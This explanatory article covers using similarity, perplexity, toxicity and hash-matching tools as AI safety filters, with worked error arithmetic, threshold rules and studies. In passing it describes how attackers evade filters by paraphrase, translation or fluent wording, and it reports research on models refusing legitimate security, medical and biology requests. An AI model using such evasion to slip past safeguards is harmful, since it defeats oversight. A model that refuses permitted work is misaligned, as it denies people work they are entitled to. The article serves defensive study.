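# Using general-purpose similarity and detection tools as AI safety filters

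## Safety filters and the tools borrowed to build them

A safety filter is a component of an AI system that scores content and blocks or flags it when the score passes a set threshold. The content may be a user's prompt, the model's output, an uploaded file, or a document intended for the training data. Many developers use a borrowed tool, which other people made for search, language modelling, comment moderation or copy detection, and put a threshold on its score instead of building the scorer themselves. The alternative is a purpose-built filter, which developers train on examples labelled under the safety policy that the filter enforces.

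Papers and product pages also call these filters "guardrails" and usually sort them by mechanism. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters for chatbots and other language models, distinguishes guardrails that follow fixed rules, those that use a classifier or a statistic, and those that use a second language model. These groups don't separate borrowed tools from purpose-built ones. The second group includes both plain thresholds on borrowed statistics and classifiers that developers trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, so filters with similar mechanisms can measure quite different things.

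### Where a filter sits

The earliest place to apply a filter is the training data. Developers score each document and drop those above a threshold before they train a model. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that relied on one toxicity tool, points out that the model never learns from documents that such a filter wrongly removes. There is also no user at this stage to complain about the mistake.

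Once the model is in service, a filter on prompts can stop a request before the model spends any computing time on it. A filter on outputs checks the answer, which is often easier to judge than an ambiguous question, but it has to wait for that answer, which adds delay. Developers can combine the two. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares a prompt filter alone with a tiered version that also checks the output, but only in some cases. Uploads need their own filter because the harmful content may be in an image rather than the accompanying text. In a letter on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI describes a filter for known abusive images that covers image uploads in all its products, with limited exemptions.

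Developers seldom rely on the filter alone. They also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits a gap in that training. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a filtered system as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model then produces harmful content. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a third layer, offline detection, which looks for misuse after it has happened.

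### From a score to a decision

*Safety settings*, Google's documentation for its Gemini models, shows how the threshold works in a commercial product. The filter rates content in categories such as harassment and dangerous activities by its probability of being unsafe, on four levels from negligible to high. The developer picks the level at which blocking starts. When the filter blocks something, the system returns an error code instead of an answer. Google warns that the rating measures probability, not severity, so content with a low rating could still cause severe harm. A developer therefore cannot use the threshold alone to stop the worst material first.

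*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline whose stages can block a prompt, allow it, or escalate it if the case is uncertain. Escalating a prompt means passing it to the next stage, which uses more compute. This kind of sequence, in which a filter that uses little compute selects the items for a more compute-intensive one to examine, is called a cascade.

### Four borrowed tools

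Embedding similarity comes from search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that similar items lie close together. OpenAI describes its text embeddings as a measure of relatedness and lists search, clustering and recommendation among their common uses. A filter compares the embedding of each new prompt with those of stored known-bad items, called the reference list, and uses the highest cosine similarity as its score. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Developers hope that people who want the same harmful thing will write prompts with similar embeddings. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) states this as the hypothesis that malicious intent occupies a connected region of the embedding space. Rebuff, an open-source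 prototype available in 2024, stored embeddings of past attacks to recognise similar ones.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Researchers use it mainly to evaluate language models, since better models have lower perplexity on ordinary text. Its use against jailbreaks dates from 2023, when researchers had just shown that a program could optimise an adversarial suffix, a string that jailbreaks a model when added to a request. Most of these strings were gibberish, so Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried blocking prompts whose perplexity was too high, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They offered this as a baseline adapted from older work on attacks against image classifiers, and said they were not aiming to invent a new defence.

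A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for rudeness, insult or hate, and it is usually trained on online comments. The best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave the conversation, and it proposes using the score to give commenters feedback and to help moderators. Since threats and harassment are often rude as well, a high score is some evidence of harm. But Conversation AI, the research effort behind the tool, advised against automated moderation in its early documentation because "the models make too many errors". Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Its definition of toxicity will remain in use through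 Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's public data and is the most used open alternative according to Hartmann and colleagues.

Hash matching comes from copy detection. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits it. The filter measures how close a new image's fingerprint is to those on a reference list. Sequence matching does a similar job for text by looking for long shared runs of words. A match is stronger evidence of harm than a result from the other tools, because someone has already judged the listed item harmful. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using hash matching for known abuse images and a trained classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn for images that may be new.

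### What the score stands for

Each of these scores measures a proxy for harm, something easier to compute that often accompanies it: resemblance to past attacks, lack of fluency, rudeness, or copying. A filter that relies on a proxy can miss harmful content that lacks it and flag harmless content that has it. A rudeness filter may miss a polite request for help poisoning someone, yet flag a victim's account of abuse because it quotes insults. A filter that looks for resemblance to past attacks may flag a student's question about how a famous jailbreak worked. A perplexity filter can miss a harmful request written in fluent prose and flag a pasted error log, and a filter that checks images against a list of known ones will miss a new harmful photograph.

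Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English, so that every one of those requests would pass. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch machine-made strings and the model's own training deals with the plain requests. A developer who installed the same filter as a general barrier against harmful prompts would have misunderstood its purpose.

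Before adopting a borrowed tool, it helps to write down one harmful item that would score low and one harmless item that would score high. If such items are common in the traffic, no choice of threshold will help much.

### Why developers borrow

The obvious reason to borrow an existing tool is that it can save money and computation. Perspective was free throughout its existence and answered in about a tenth of a second. It accepted short texts without preparation and returned a single number that anyone could set a threshold on. A second language model can analyse a prompt more thoroughly, but Wang and colleagues note that it needs far more computation than rules or small classifiers do.

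In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) build a filter from the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before a language model processes it. Text in a cipher or an unusual encoding breaks into shorter pieces than normal prose, so the average number of characters per piece can serve as a score for disguised text. The system has to cut up the text anyway, so the filter adds almost no computation. They propose using it both to check live prompts and to clean training data.

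Availability and habit also influence which tools people borrow, and availability matters most to small teams. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to Meta's hash-matching technology, lists of known abuse material from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a matching service for small businesses that takes very little technical expertise to install. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective spread partly because earlier studies had used it and later researchers wanted comparable numbers, whether or not it was the most valid tool.

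Borrowing also spares developers some, but not all, of the work of labelling data. Alanova and colleagues correctly call their embedding filter training-free, but it still depends on labelled prompts. They started its reference list with 15,237 prompts marked as unsafe in a public dataset. They removed duplicates and malformed entries, checked the remaining labels with two purpose-built filters, and kept 13,811 prompts. They then needed more labelled prompts, both harmful and harmless, to choose the threshold.

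### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a filter is tested on 100 harmful and 900 harmless items, and it flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags, which is 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, which is 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 80 of 125, or 64%. Its accuracy, the share of all items that it classifies correctly, is 93.5%. This sounds better than it is, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 90%.

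Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Here it is 10%. If there were only 10 harmful items alongside the same 900 harmless ones, the same filter would catch 8 of them and still wrongly flag 45 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 15%.

All of these figures apply to a single threshold. If a high score means danger, lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. Alanova and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest recall among those that wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. Users of Perspective, which scores comments from 0 to 1, often just choose a threshold such as 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues object that the scale has no fixed meaning in real traffic, because Jigsaw normalised it on data that was half toxic and half not. A score of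 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a particular site are harmful.

AUC summarises a filter's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table's items form 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, and an AUC of 0.9 means that 81,000 of them are in the right order. Two filters can both have an AUC of 0.9 but perform very differently at low false-positive rates. If a filter scores 90 of the harmful items above every harmless one and the other 10 below them all, it can catch 90% of the harmful items with no false alarms. If it instead gives its highest scores to 90 harmless items, followed by all 100 harmful ones and then the remaining 810 harmless ones, it catches nothing at any false-positive rate below 10%.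 Recall at a stated false-positive rate is therefore more informative for a filter that must rarely disturb honest users.

Jailbreak studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the filter and draw a harmful answer from the model. The model refuses some attacks on its own, so this rate can be low even when the filter misses many attacks.

### Three ways to fail

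A filter can do well in testing but poorly in use, and the fix depends on the cause. The mildest cause is ordinary variation in wording. People who aren't trying to evade the filter may use slang, misspell words or surround the same request with a long story, and some versions fall on the wrong side of the threshold. A test on held-out examples, which the developer kept out of the reference list and the tuning, will already show these errors.

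A test on held-out examples will not show distribution shift, because those examples come from the same source as the data developers used to build or tune the filter. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the data the filter receives in use. Borrowed tools often face it from the first day. Perspective's models learned from comments people wrote to each other, whereas a prompt is usually an instruction to a machine. Conversation AI expected its models to miss kinds of toxicity they had not been trained on and to falsely flag comments that resembled earlier toxic ones. A sign of shift is a recall or false-positive rate that stays steady on the benchmark but changes on a labelled sample of real traffic.

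An attacker who adapts to the filter is a harder problem because they look for its errors deliberately. Someone whose prompt is blocked can reword it while keeping the meaning, which is called paraphrase evasion, and then reuse whichever version passes. A filter with 99% recall on a fixed test set may catch none of that person's later prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore specified what their attacker knew about the filter and how much computation the attacker could use. They consider a defence valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if attackers can still break it. Recall on a fixed list of old attacks does not measure that increase.

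### The purpose-built alternative

A purpose-built filter is designed around a policy rather than an existing score. Many are guard models, which developers make from a language model; Llama Guard is a well-known example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system at the AI company Anthropic, trained on synthetic examples that follow a written policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To set the threshold for one version, the researchers ran the filter on a public collection of chatbot conversations and chose the value at which it would refuse 0.1% of them. Training on the policy makes the score a closer measure of the harm, but the labelled examples are still a proxy for everything the policy covers, traffic can still shift, and attackers can still adapt. Purpose-built filters also still raise false alarms. Before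 the release of its Astra model, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to the cyberattacks they are meant to prevent.

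## Deciding what the filter must catch and what its errors cost

A developer can settle much of a filter's design before looking at any tool. The developer first writes a policy and estimates how much traffic violates it. The next step is to estimate how much harm each kind of error does, and to use these estimates to set the highest acceptable false-positive rate.

### Writing the policy

If a policy is only "block cyberattacks", whoever labels the test data has to decide the hard cases. Anthropic publishes a more usable policy for the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The policy sorts security requests into four categories and lists examples under each. Writing or debugging malware is prohibited. Developing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) is "high-risk dual use" because professional testers do it too. The filters block it until Anthropic can better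 control who gets access. Looking for flaws that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", which the filters partly allow. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign.

The most useful examples are pairs of similar requests, only one of which the filter should catch, such as debugging malware and reverse-engineering it. If two labellers disagree about a pair, the policy needs another sentence to settle it. Anthropic also lists topics outside these filters' scope, such as fraud and cheating in games, so that testers don't count unflagged requests on those topics as misses.

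*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes deciding where a category belongs by rating each request on five properties: how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The last property is easy to forget, but it largely determines the number of false alarms.

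Each borderline example should appear in several wordings. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) gave chatbots groups of prompts that reworded the same request, about 10,700 prompts in all. Automated checks had rated the prompts as not clearly harmful. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals seriously conflicted with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

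Some developers also block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, where a request close to what the policy prohibits passes only if it looks clearly safe. The margin is worth recording separately from the policy so that people can later tell which false alarms were deliberate.

### Estimating the base rate

The base rate has to come from a random sample of all traffic, because user complaints and items flagged by an existing filter will distort it. The sample also has to be large, because harmful items are usually rare. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will contain ten harmful ones on average, but it could easily contain 5 or 16 by chance. The developer would then estimate anything from 0.25% to 0.8%, so it is safer to use a range in the calculations than a single number.

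Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts a day, of which 5,000 are harmful, and a filter has 90% recall. It catches 4,500 harmful prompts and misses 500. Its false-positive rate then decides what the flags are worth:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | All flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,750 | 54,250 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 14,450 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 5,495 | 82% |

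Even for the filter with a 1% false-positive rate, more than two thirds of flags are wrong. If only 2,500 prompts a day were harmful, its precision would fall to 18%. The three rows describe different filters, since lowering one filter's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would normally lower its recall as well.

### Pricing the errors

The harm from misses and false alarms doesn't have to be measured in money, because only the ratio between the two matters. The expected harm of a miss is the harm the answer would do, multiplied by the chance that the model would actually give it. That chance can be small. When Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested three cloud platforms in early 2025, the model often refused the attacks that got past the input filters. With a false alarm, the user loses some work and the provider may lose a customer. In Axios' *Anthropic releases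 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe filters that detect cyberattack requests by reading the internal activations of the model they protect. The researchers chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The miss rate had a weight of 5 and the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because they considered occasional errors on those questions acceptable.

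These weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't mean that one false alarm is worse than one miss. In the million-prompt example, one percentage point of false positives is 9,950 prompts and one percentage point of misses is 50. Weights of 50 for false positives and 5 for misses would therefore treat one miss as about as bad as 20 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. At that weight, the filter design they later selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attack prompts. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and missed 9% of the short attacks.

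Anthropic treated misses as much more serious in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

### From prices to a threshold

Suppose a filter gives a prompt the score s. Let h(s) be the share of harmful prompts that get this score and b(s) the share of harmless ones that do. The score's likelihood ratio is h(s) / b(s). If p is the base rate, the share of all prompts that are harmful, then harmful prompts with this score make up p × h(s) of all traffic, and harmless ones make up (1 − p) × b(s).

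Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing every prompt with this score costs M × p × h(s) per prompt of traffic, and blocking them all costs F × (1 − p) × b(s). Blocking is cheaper when the first amount is larger, which rearranges to:

**h(s) / b(s) > (F / M) × ((1 − p) / p)**

In the example there are 199 harmless prompts for every harmful one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should block a prompt only when its score is more than 199 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to about 10. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the ratio drops to 0.2, and the filter should block even some prompts whose scores are more common among harmless prompts. A developer who fears a catastrophe can therefore have good reason to block most prompts on a subject.

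The likelihood ratio is easy to estimate from labelled test data. If 6% of the harmful test prompts and 0.3% of the harmless ones score between 0.80 and 0.85, the ratio in that band is 20. The test set can be half harmful and half harmless, because the base rate appears only on the right-hand side of the rule.

A single threshold is correct only if the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless prompts rises with the score, and this may not hold for a tool built for another purpose. For example, a prompt almost identical to a famous jailbreak may well come from someone studying it, while a looser variant may come from someone using it. The highest-scoring prompts are therefore worth checking separately.

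The developer can work out the highest tolerable false-positive rate without a tool to test. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the 4,500 catches in the example justify up to 90,000 false alarms, or 9% of harmless prompts. Above that rate, having no filter would be better. Other limits are usually tighter, and the filter has to meet the lowest one that applies. If people review every flag and each review takes a minute, 30 reviewers working eight hours can handle 14,400 flags a day, which allows a false-positive rate of about 1%. If the product blocks people outright and the developer wants at least half of the blocks to be right, the limit is 0.45%.

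The same arithmetic helps in choosing between products. Unit 42 set every filter to its strictest level and sent each one 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. One platform's input filter blocked 112 jailbreaks and 6 harmless prompts. Another blocked 114 jailbreaks and 131 harmless prompts, 95 of which were maths questions. At the example's traffic, switching to the second filter would catch about 80 more harmful prompts a day but raise about 124,000 more false alarms a day. The switch is worthwhile only if one missed harmful prompt does more harm than about 1,500 false alarms.

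### Why a high AUC can mislead

AUC is the filter's recall averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A filter for a busy product often has to keep its false-positive rate below 1%, and that range makes up only a hundredth of the average, so a high AUC is weak evidence of good recall there.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.95. Recall is then 75% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 50% at 1%, and 22% at 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, the filter in the example would catch about 1,100 of the 5,000 harmful prompts. Most of the AUC comes from thresholds that would flag tens of thousands of harmless prompts a day, which the developer has already ruled out.

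### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles the harm. The filter design that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If such questions made up 2% of a product's harmless traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would be only about 0.8%, even though security staff would get a false alarm on about one prompt in 15. Developers should therefore measure the rate separately for each group they expect the filter to affect.

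*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models refused legitimate security requests, using 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and zero for log analysis. It was also higher when users said they had authorisation (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). The models date from 2024 and the refusals were their own, not those of a separate filter, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. But a prompt's embedding predicted refusal much better than a list of attack words and authorisation phrases did, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.57, so a filter built on embedding similarity could easily block the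 same users.

Newer safeguards have eased some of this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, still go to a different model.

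For clinicians, the choice of filter affects both how many harmful queries get through and how many harmless ones are blocked. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters on high-risk medical queries. The guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation tool raised almost no false alarms but caught only 46% of the harmful queries.

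Ordinary medical questions seem to cause less trouble. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four commercial models in nine languages and found explicit refusals in at most 0.44% of answers. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, probably only six and eight answers. This is weak evidence of a language gap, but enough to justify checking for one. Toxicity classifiers can also put speakers of some dialects at a disadvantage.

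Refusal rates vary most for biology researchers. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models given identical biology prompts refused between 0.6% and 94.9% of them. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. Anthropic later rewrote its biology policy to spell out benign uses and retrained the filter, which cut biology interventions by about 85%. This mainly helped people with health and educational questions. Requests for professional biology research still go to a less capable model unless the user has joined an access programme.

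### The father whose photo Google flagged

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. When his wife arranged a video consultation, a nurse asked for photos in advance. His Android phone backed the photos up to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost his phone number and more than a decade of email, contacts and photos. Police investigated him and concluded that no crime had occurred. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes his case and that of a father in Houston, who had almost the same experience a day later.

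The New York Times reports that a classifier flagged the photos, one Google introduced in 2018 to recognise abuse images nobody had seen before. Google's statement, as Gizmodo quoted it, mentions both hash matching and artificial intelligence without saying which one flagged them. Hash matching, the best-known tool for finding abuse images, looks for copies of known images, and these photos were new. So the first error came from a purpose-built filter, and the case is no evidence about false matches between hashes.

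Human review didn't prevent the harm either. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. They then went through the rest of the account and objected to a family video. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google employees looked at all of the father's photos of family and friends. Google now says it reviews appeals in such cases up to twice and reinstates the account if the appeal succeeds.

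Acting on a correct flag can also harm an innocent user. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended an app developer's accounts after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset without knowing that it contained abuse images. He couldn't get into his accounts for months. More precise image detection would not have helped him, because the damage came from what Google did after the flag.

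### Choosing the response to a flag

The harm a false alarm does depends largely on how the system responds to a flag, so each response needs its own threshold. In the blocking rule, F becomes the harm that the response does to a harmless user, and M becomes the harm that it prevents.

Blocking a request prevents the most harm immediately, and a wrongly flagged user loses one answer. Suspending an account harms that user far more, so it requires much stronger evidence. On Fable 5, Anthropic uses a milder form of blocking that sends flagged requests to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, so the filter can use a lower threshold.

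A warning barely inconveniences honest users, but it stops only people who choose to heed it, and it shows attackers that the filter flagged them. Human reviewers can consider context that the score misses, but review is slow and expensive, and it exposes private material to strangers. Logging interrupts nobody and suits misuse that becomes visible only over many requests. But it prevents nothing by itself, and the stored records also carry a privacy risk.

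OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that temporarily revokes access to the company's cyber models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

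*Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. A person should review the first match to an unverified list entry, but the service may remove later matches directly if it has enough confidence in the tool. Ofcom wants services to balance precision against recall by considering how common the material is, what share of detections are false, and how well their review catches those errors. Services should record in writing how they struck that balance and check it at least every six months.

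## Using embedding similarity to block text that resembles known attacks

Embedding similarity works well against attacks that people copy from each other. It is bad at detecting harmful requests in general, mainly because a harmless text can resemble a harmful one in every way an embedding model learns to measure.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The developer runs every item on the reference list through an embedding model and divides each embedding by its length. After this step, called normalising, the cosine similarity of two embeddings equals their dot product: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. If f(x) is the normalised embedding of a new prompt x, and c is that of an item on the list C, the filter's score is:

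**s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C**

resk-llm-ts' *Vector DB integration*, the documentation of a programming library, describes essentially this score and blocks a prompt above the threshold before it reaches the language model.

Comparing a prompt's embedding with the list takes little computation. With 1,024 numbers per embedding and 13,811 items on the list, it needs about 14 million multiplications per prompt, far fewer than even a small language model needs to process a sentence. Producing the prompt's embedding takes most of the time.

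Only the stored attack nearest to the prompt affects the score. This makes the filter easy to inspect, because it can report which stored attack triggered a block. But one badly chosen entry can block many harmless prompts with similar embeddings, whatever else is on the list.

Vigil, an open-source scanner from 2023, runs such a lookup alongside hand-written text patterns, a trained classifier and other checks. Its sample output shows a favorable case, in which the test prompt is a well-known prompt injection (text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's). The stored copy is at a distance of almost zero from the prompt, and four close rewordings are at distances between 0.03 and 0.07. According to Vigil's instructions, the lookup works only if the same embedding model processes both the list and the new prompts. A developer who changes the embedding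 model therefore has to embed the whole list again and set a new threshold.

Rebuff can add to its own list of known attacks. It hides a marker in the developer's instructions to the model, and if the marker appears in an answer, it stores the embedding of the prompt that caused the leak. Vigil can add a prompt when enough of its scanners flag it, according to Help Net Security's *Vigil*. Automatic additions help against new attacks, but any harmless prompt added by mistake will cause false alarms on similar prompts. Both tools are more useful as examples than as products, because Rebuff's developers archived it in May 2025, as AppSec Santa reports, and Vigil's creator told Help Net Security that he didn't expect people to use it directly in production.

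### A test on four benchmarks

In April 2026, Alanova and colleagues published a test of whether this filter, using a list of 13,811 English attack prompts, would also catch attacks in other languages. They translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with both Google Translate and an open translation model, and compared three embedding models on four benchmarks.

Two of the benchmarks consist mainly of prompt injections that follow familiar templates. One of these comes from the same dataset as the reference list. The other two, JailbreakBench and Nvidia's Aegis dataset, contain more varied harmful requests. The researchers used all 200 prompts in JailbreakBench and samples of 1,000 from the larger datasets, half of them harmful. With their main embedding model, BGE-M3, they got these results in English:

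| Benchmark | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injections from the list's own dataset | 0.83 | 25.6% |
| Injections from another dataset | 0.993 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 or 0.72 | 23.0% |
| Aegis | 0.62 | 3.3% |

The study's tables give different AUCs for JailbreakBench, and its appendix gives recalls of 98.7% and 5.1% where the main table has 91.9% and 3.3%. These discrepancies hardly matter because the gap between the benchmarks is so wide. The gap was similar with the other two embedding models, which caught 95.2% and 93.8% of the injections from the other dataset but only 3.9% and 3.8% of the harmful requests in Aegis.

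In the example of one million prompts a day, 5,000 of them harmful, the filter catches 4,595 harmful prompts if its recall is 91.9% and 165 if its recall is 3.3%. It raises 9,950 false alarms either way, so its precision is 32% in the first case and under 2% in the second. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, catching 165 harmful prompts justifies only 3,300 false alarms, and the developer would be better off without the filter. A lower threshold doesn't fix this. At a threshold of 0.619, the filter catches half of the harmful requests in Aegis but flags 29% of the harmless ones, which in the example means 2,495 catches and about 291,500 false alarms.

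The low recall on the list's own dataset is more surprising, since the list and the test prompts come from the same source and distribution shift cannot easily explain it. Recall seems to be low because many of the harmless prompts in that dataset also lie close to the list. At a threshold that catches 78% of the attacks, the filter flags 28% of the harmless prompts.

The right threshold depends heavily on the harmless traffic. To keep false positives near or below 1% in English, the researchers needed a threshold of 0.60 on the injections from the other dataset, but 0.78 or 0.79 on the remaining three benchmarks. A filter tuned on those injections would flag at least 29% of harmless prompts in traffic like Aegis. A developer can measure the false positive rate without any examples of attacks by running the filter on a sample of ordinary prompts from the product.

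An English list of known attacks can catch attacks in other languages if they follow templates. BGE-M3 caught between 78.5% and 87.7% of the translated injections from the other dataset. But the choice of embedding model matters more after translation. On one set of Chinese translations from the list's own dataset, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of the attacks and multilingual-e5-large only 4.8%. Translated prompts tend to score lower against an English list, so each language needs its own threshold.

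### How much harm the filter prevented

The researchers also sent the harmful prompts to three language models, with and without the filter, and counted the successful attacks. On average, the filter reduced successful attacks by 96% on the list's own dataset, 50% on the other injections, 44% on JailbreakBench and 19% on Aegis.

The 96% figure cannot come from a filter with a 1% false-positive rate. In one of the Russian tests, five attacks passed the filter and succeeded, which the study reports as 62.5% of the harmful prompts that passed. That means only eight of the 500 harmful prompts passed, so recall was over 98%. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall on the same translations was 22%. This test must therefore have used a much lower similarity threshold, and the study does not report how many harmless prompts that threshold would have blocked. The JailbreakBench figure has the same problem.

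The results for the other injection dataset do fit a strict threshold. They suggest that recall overstates the harm the filter prevents. In one Russian test, 94 of the 500 attacks succeeded without the filter. The filter blocked about 358 attacks, or 72%, but only 50 of those would have succeeded. The 21 tests cover three models, each with the English attacks and six sets of translations. In 19 of them, the attacks that passed the filter succeeded more often than attacks did overall. A likely reason is that widely copied attacks are the easiest to match and also the ones developers have already trained their models to refuse. Some rows of the results are identical for two models, which looks like a copying error, so the exact counts may be unreliable.

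### What a longer list adds

Adding more known attacks seems the obvious way to raise recall. But the score is a maximum over the list, so a new item can raise a prompt's score and can never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a longer list therefore cannot reduce false alarms, and in practice it usually adds some. Alanova and colleagues measured this on the list's own dataset by using only part of the list. The Russian prompts here are those from the open translation model:

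| Share of the list used | English recall | English false-positive rate | Russian recall | Russian false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94.8% | 63.2% | 64.5% | 23.2% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 30.5% |
| 75% | 97.1% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 35.1% |
| 100% | 98.1% | 80.1% | 81.6% | 43.9% |

These rates are consistent with a threshold of about 0.66, which the researchers propose for all languages. With the full list, that threshold would block four in five of this dataset's harmless English prompts.

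The study's other figures suggest that a longer list didn't catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Half the list caught 72.0% of the Russian attacks at a false-positive rate of 30.5%. The full list, with a slightly higher threshold, caught 71.1% at 29.5%. Doubling the list therefore had about the same effect as lowering the threshold. This comparison is weak evidence of what happens at false-positive rates near 1%, and new items may well help if they represent a kind of attack that the list lacks. A developer can test this by resetting the threshold after each addition to keep the false-positive rate the same, then checking whether recall has gone up. It also makes sense to remove items that keep matching harmless prompts.

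### Why harmless questions score high

An embedding model learns from examples of texts that belong together. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, describe two common training goals, placing similar texts close together and placing questions close to their answers. Neither requires the model to distinguish a harmful purpose from a harmless one. For example, a request to write a phishing email shares a subject and much of its vocabulary with a question about how such emails fool people. The same article might also help with both, so either goal tends to bring their embeddings together.

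Copied jailbreaks are an exception because their wording is distinctive. A long role-play script that tells a model to forget its rules resembles other copies of the script far more than it resembles an ordinary question. Similar wording is good evidence for these attacks, which would explain the high recall on templated injections.

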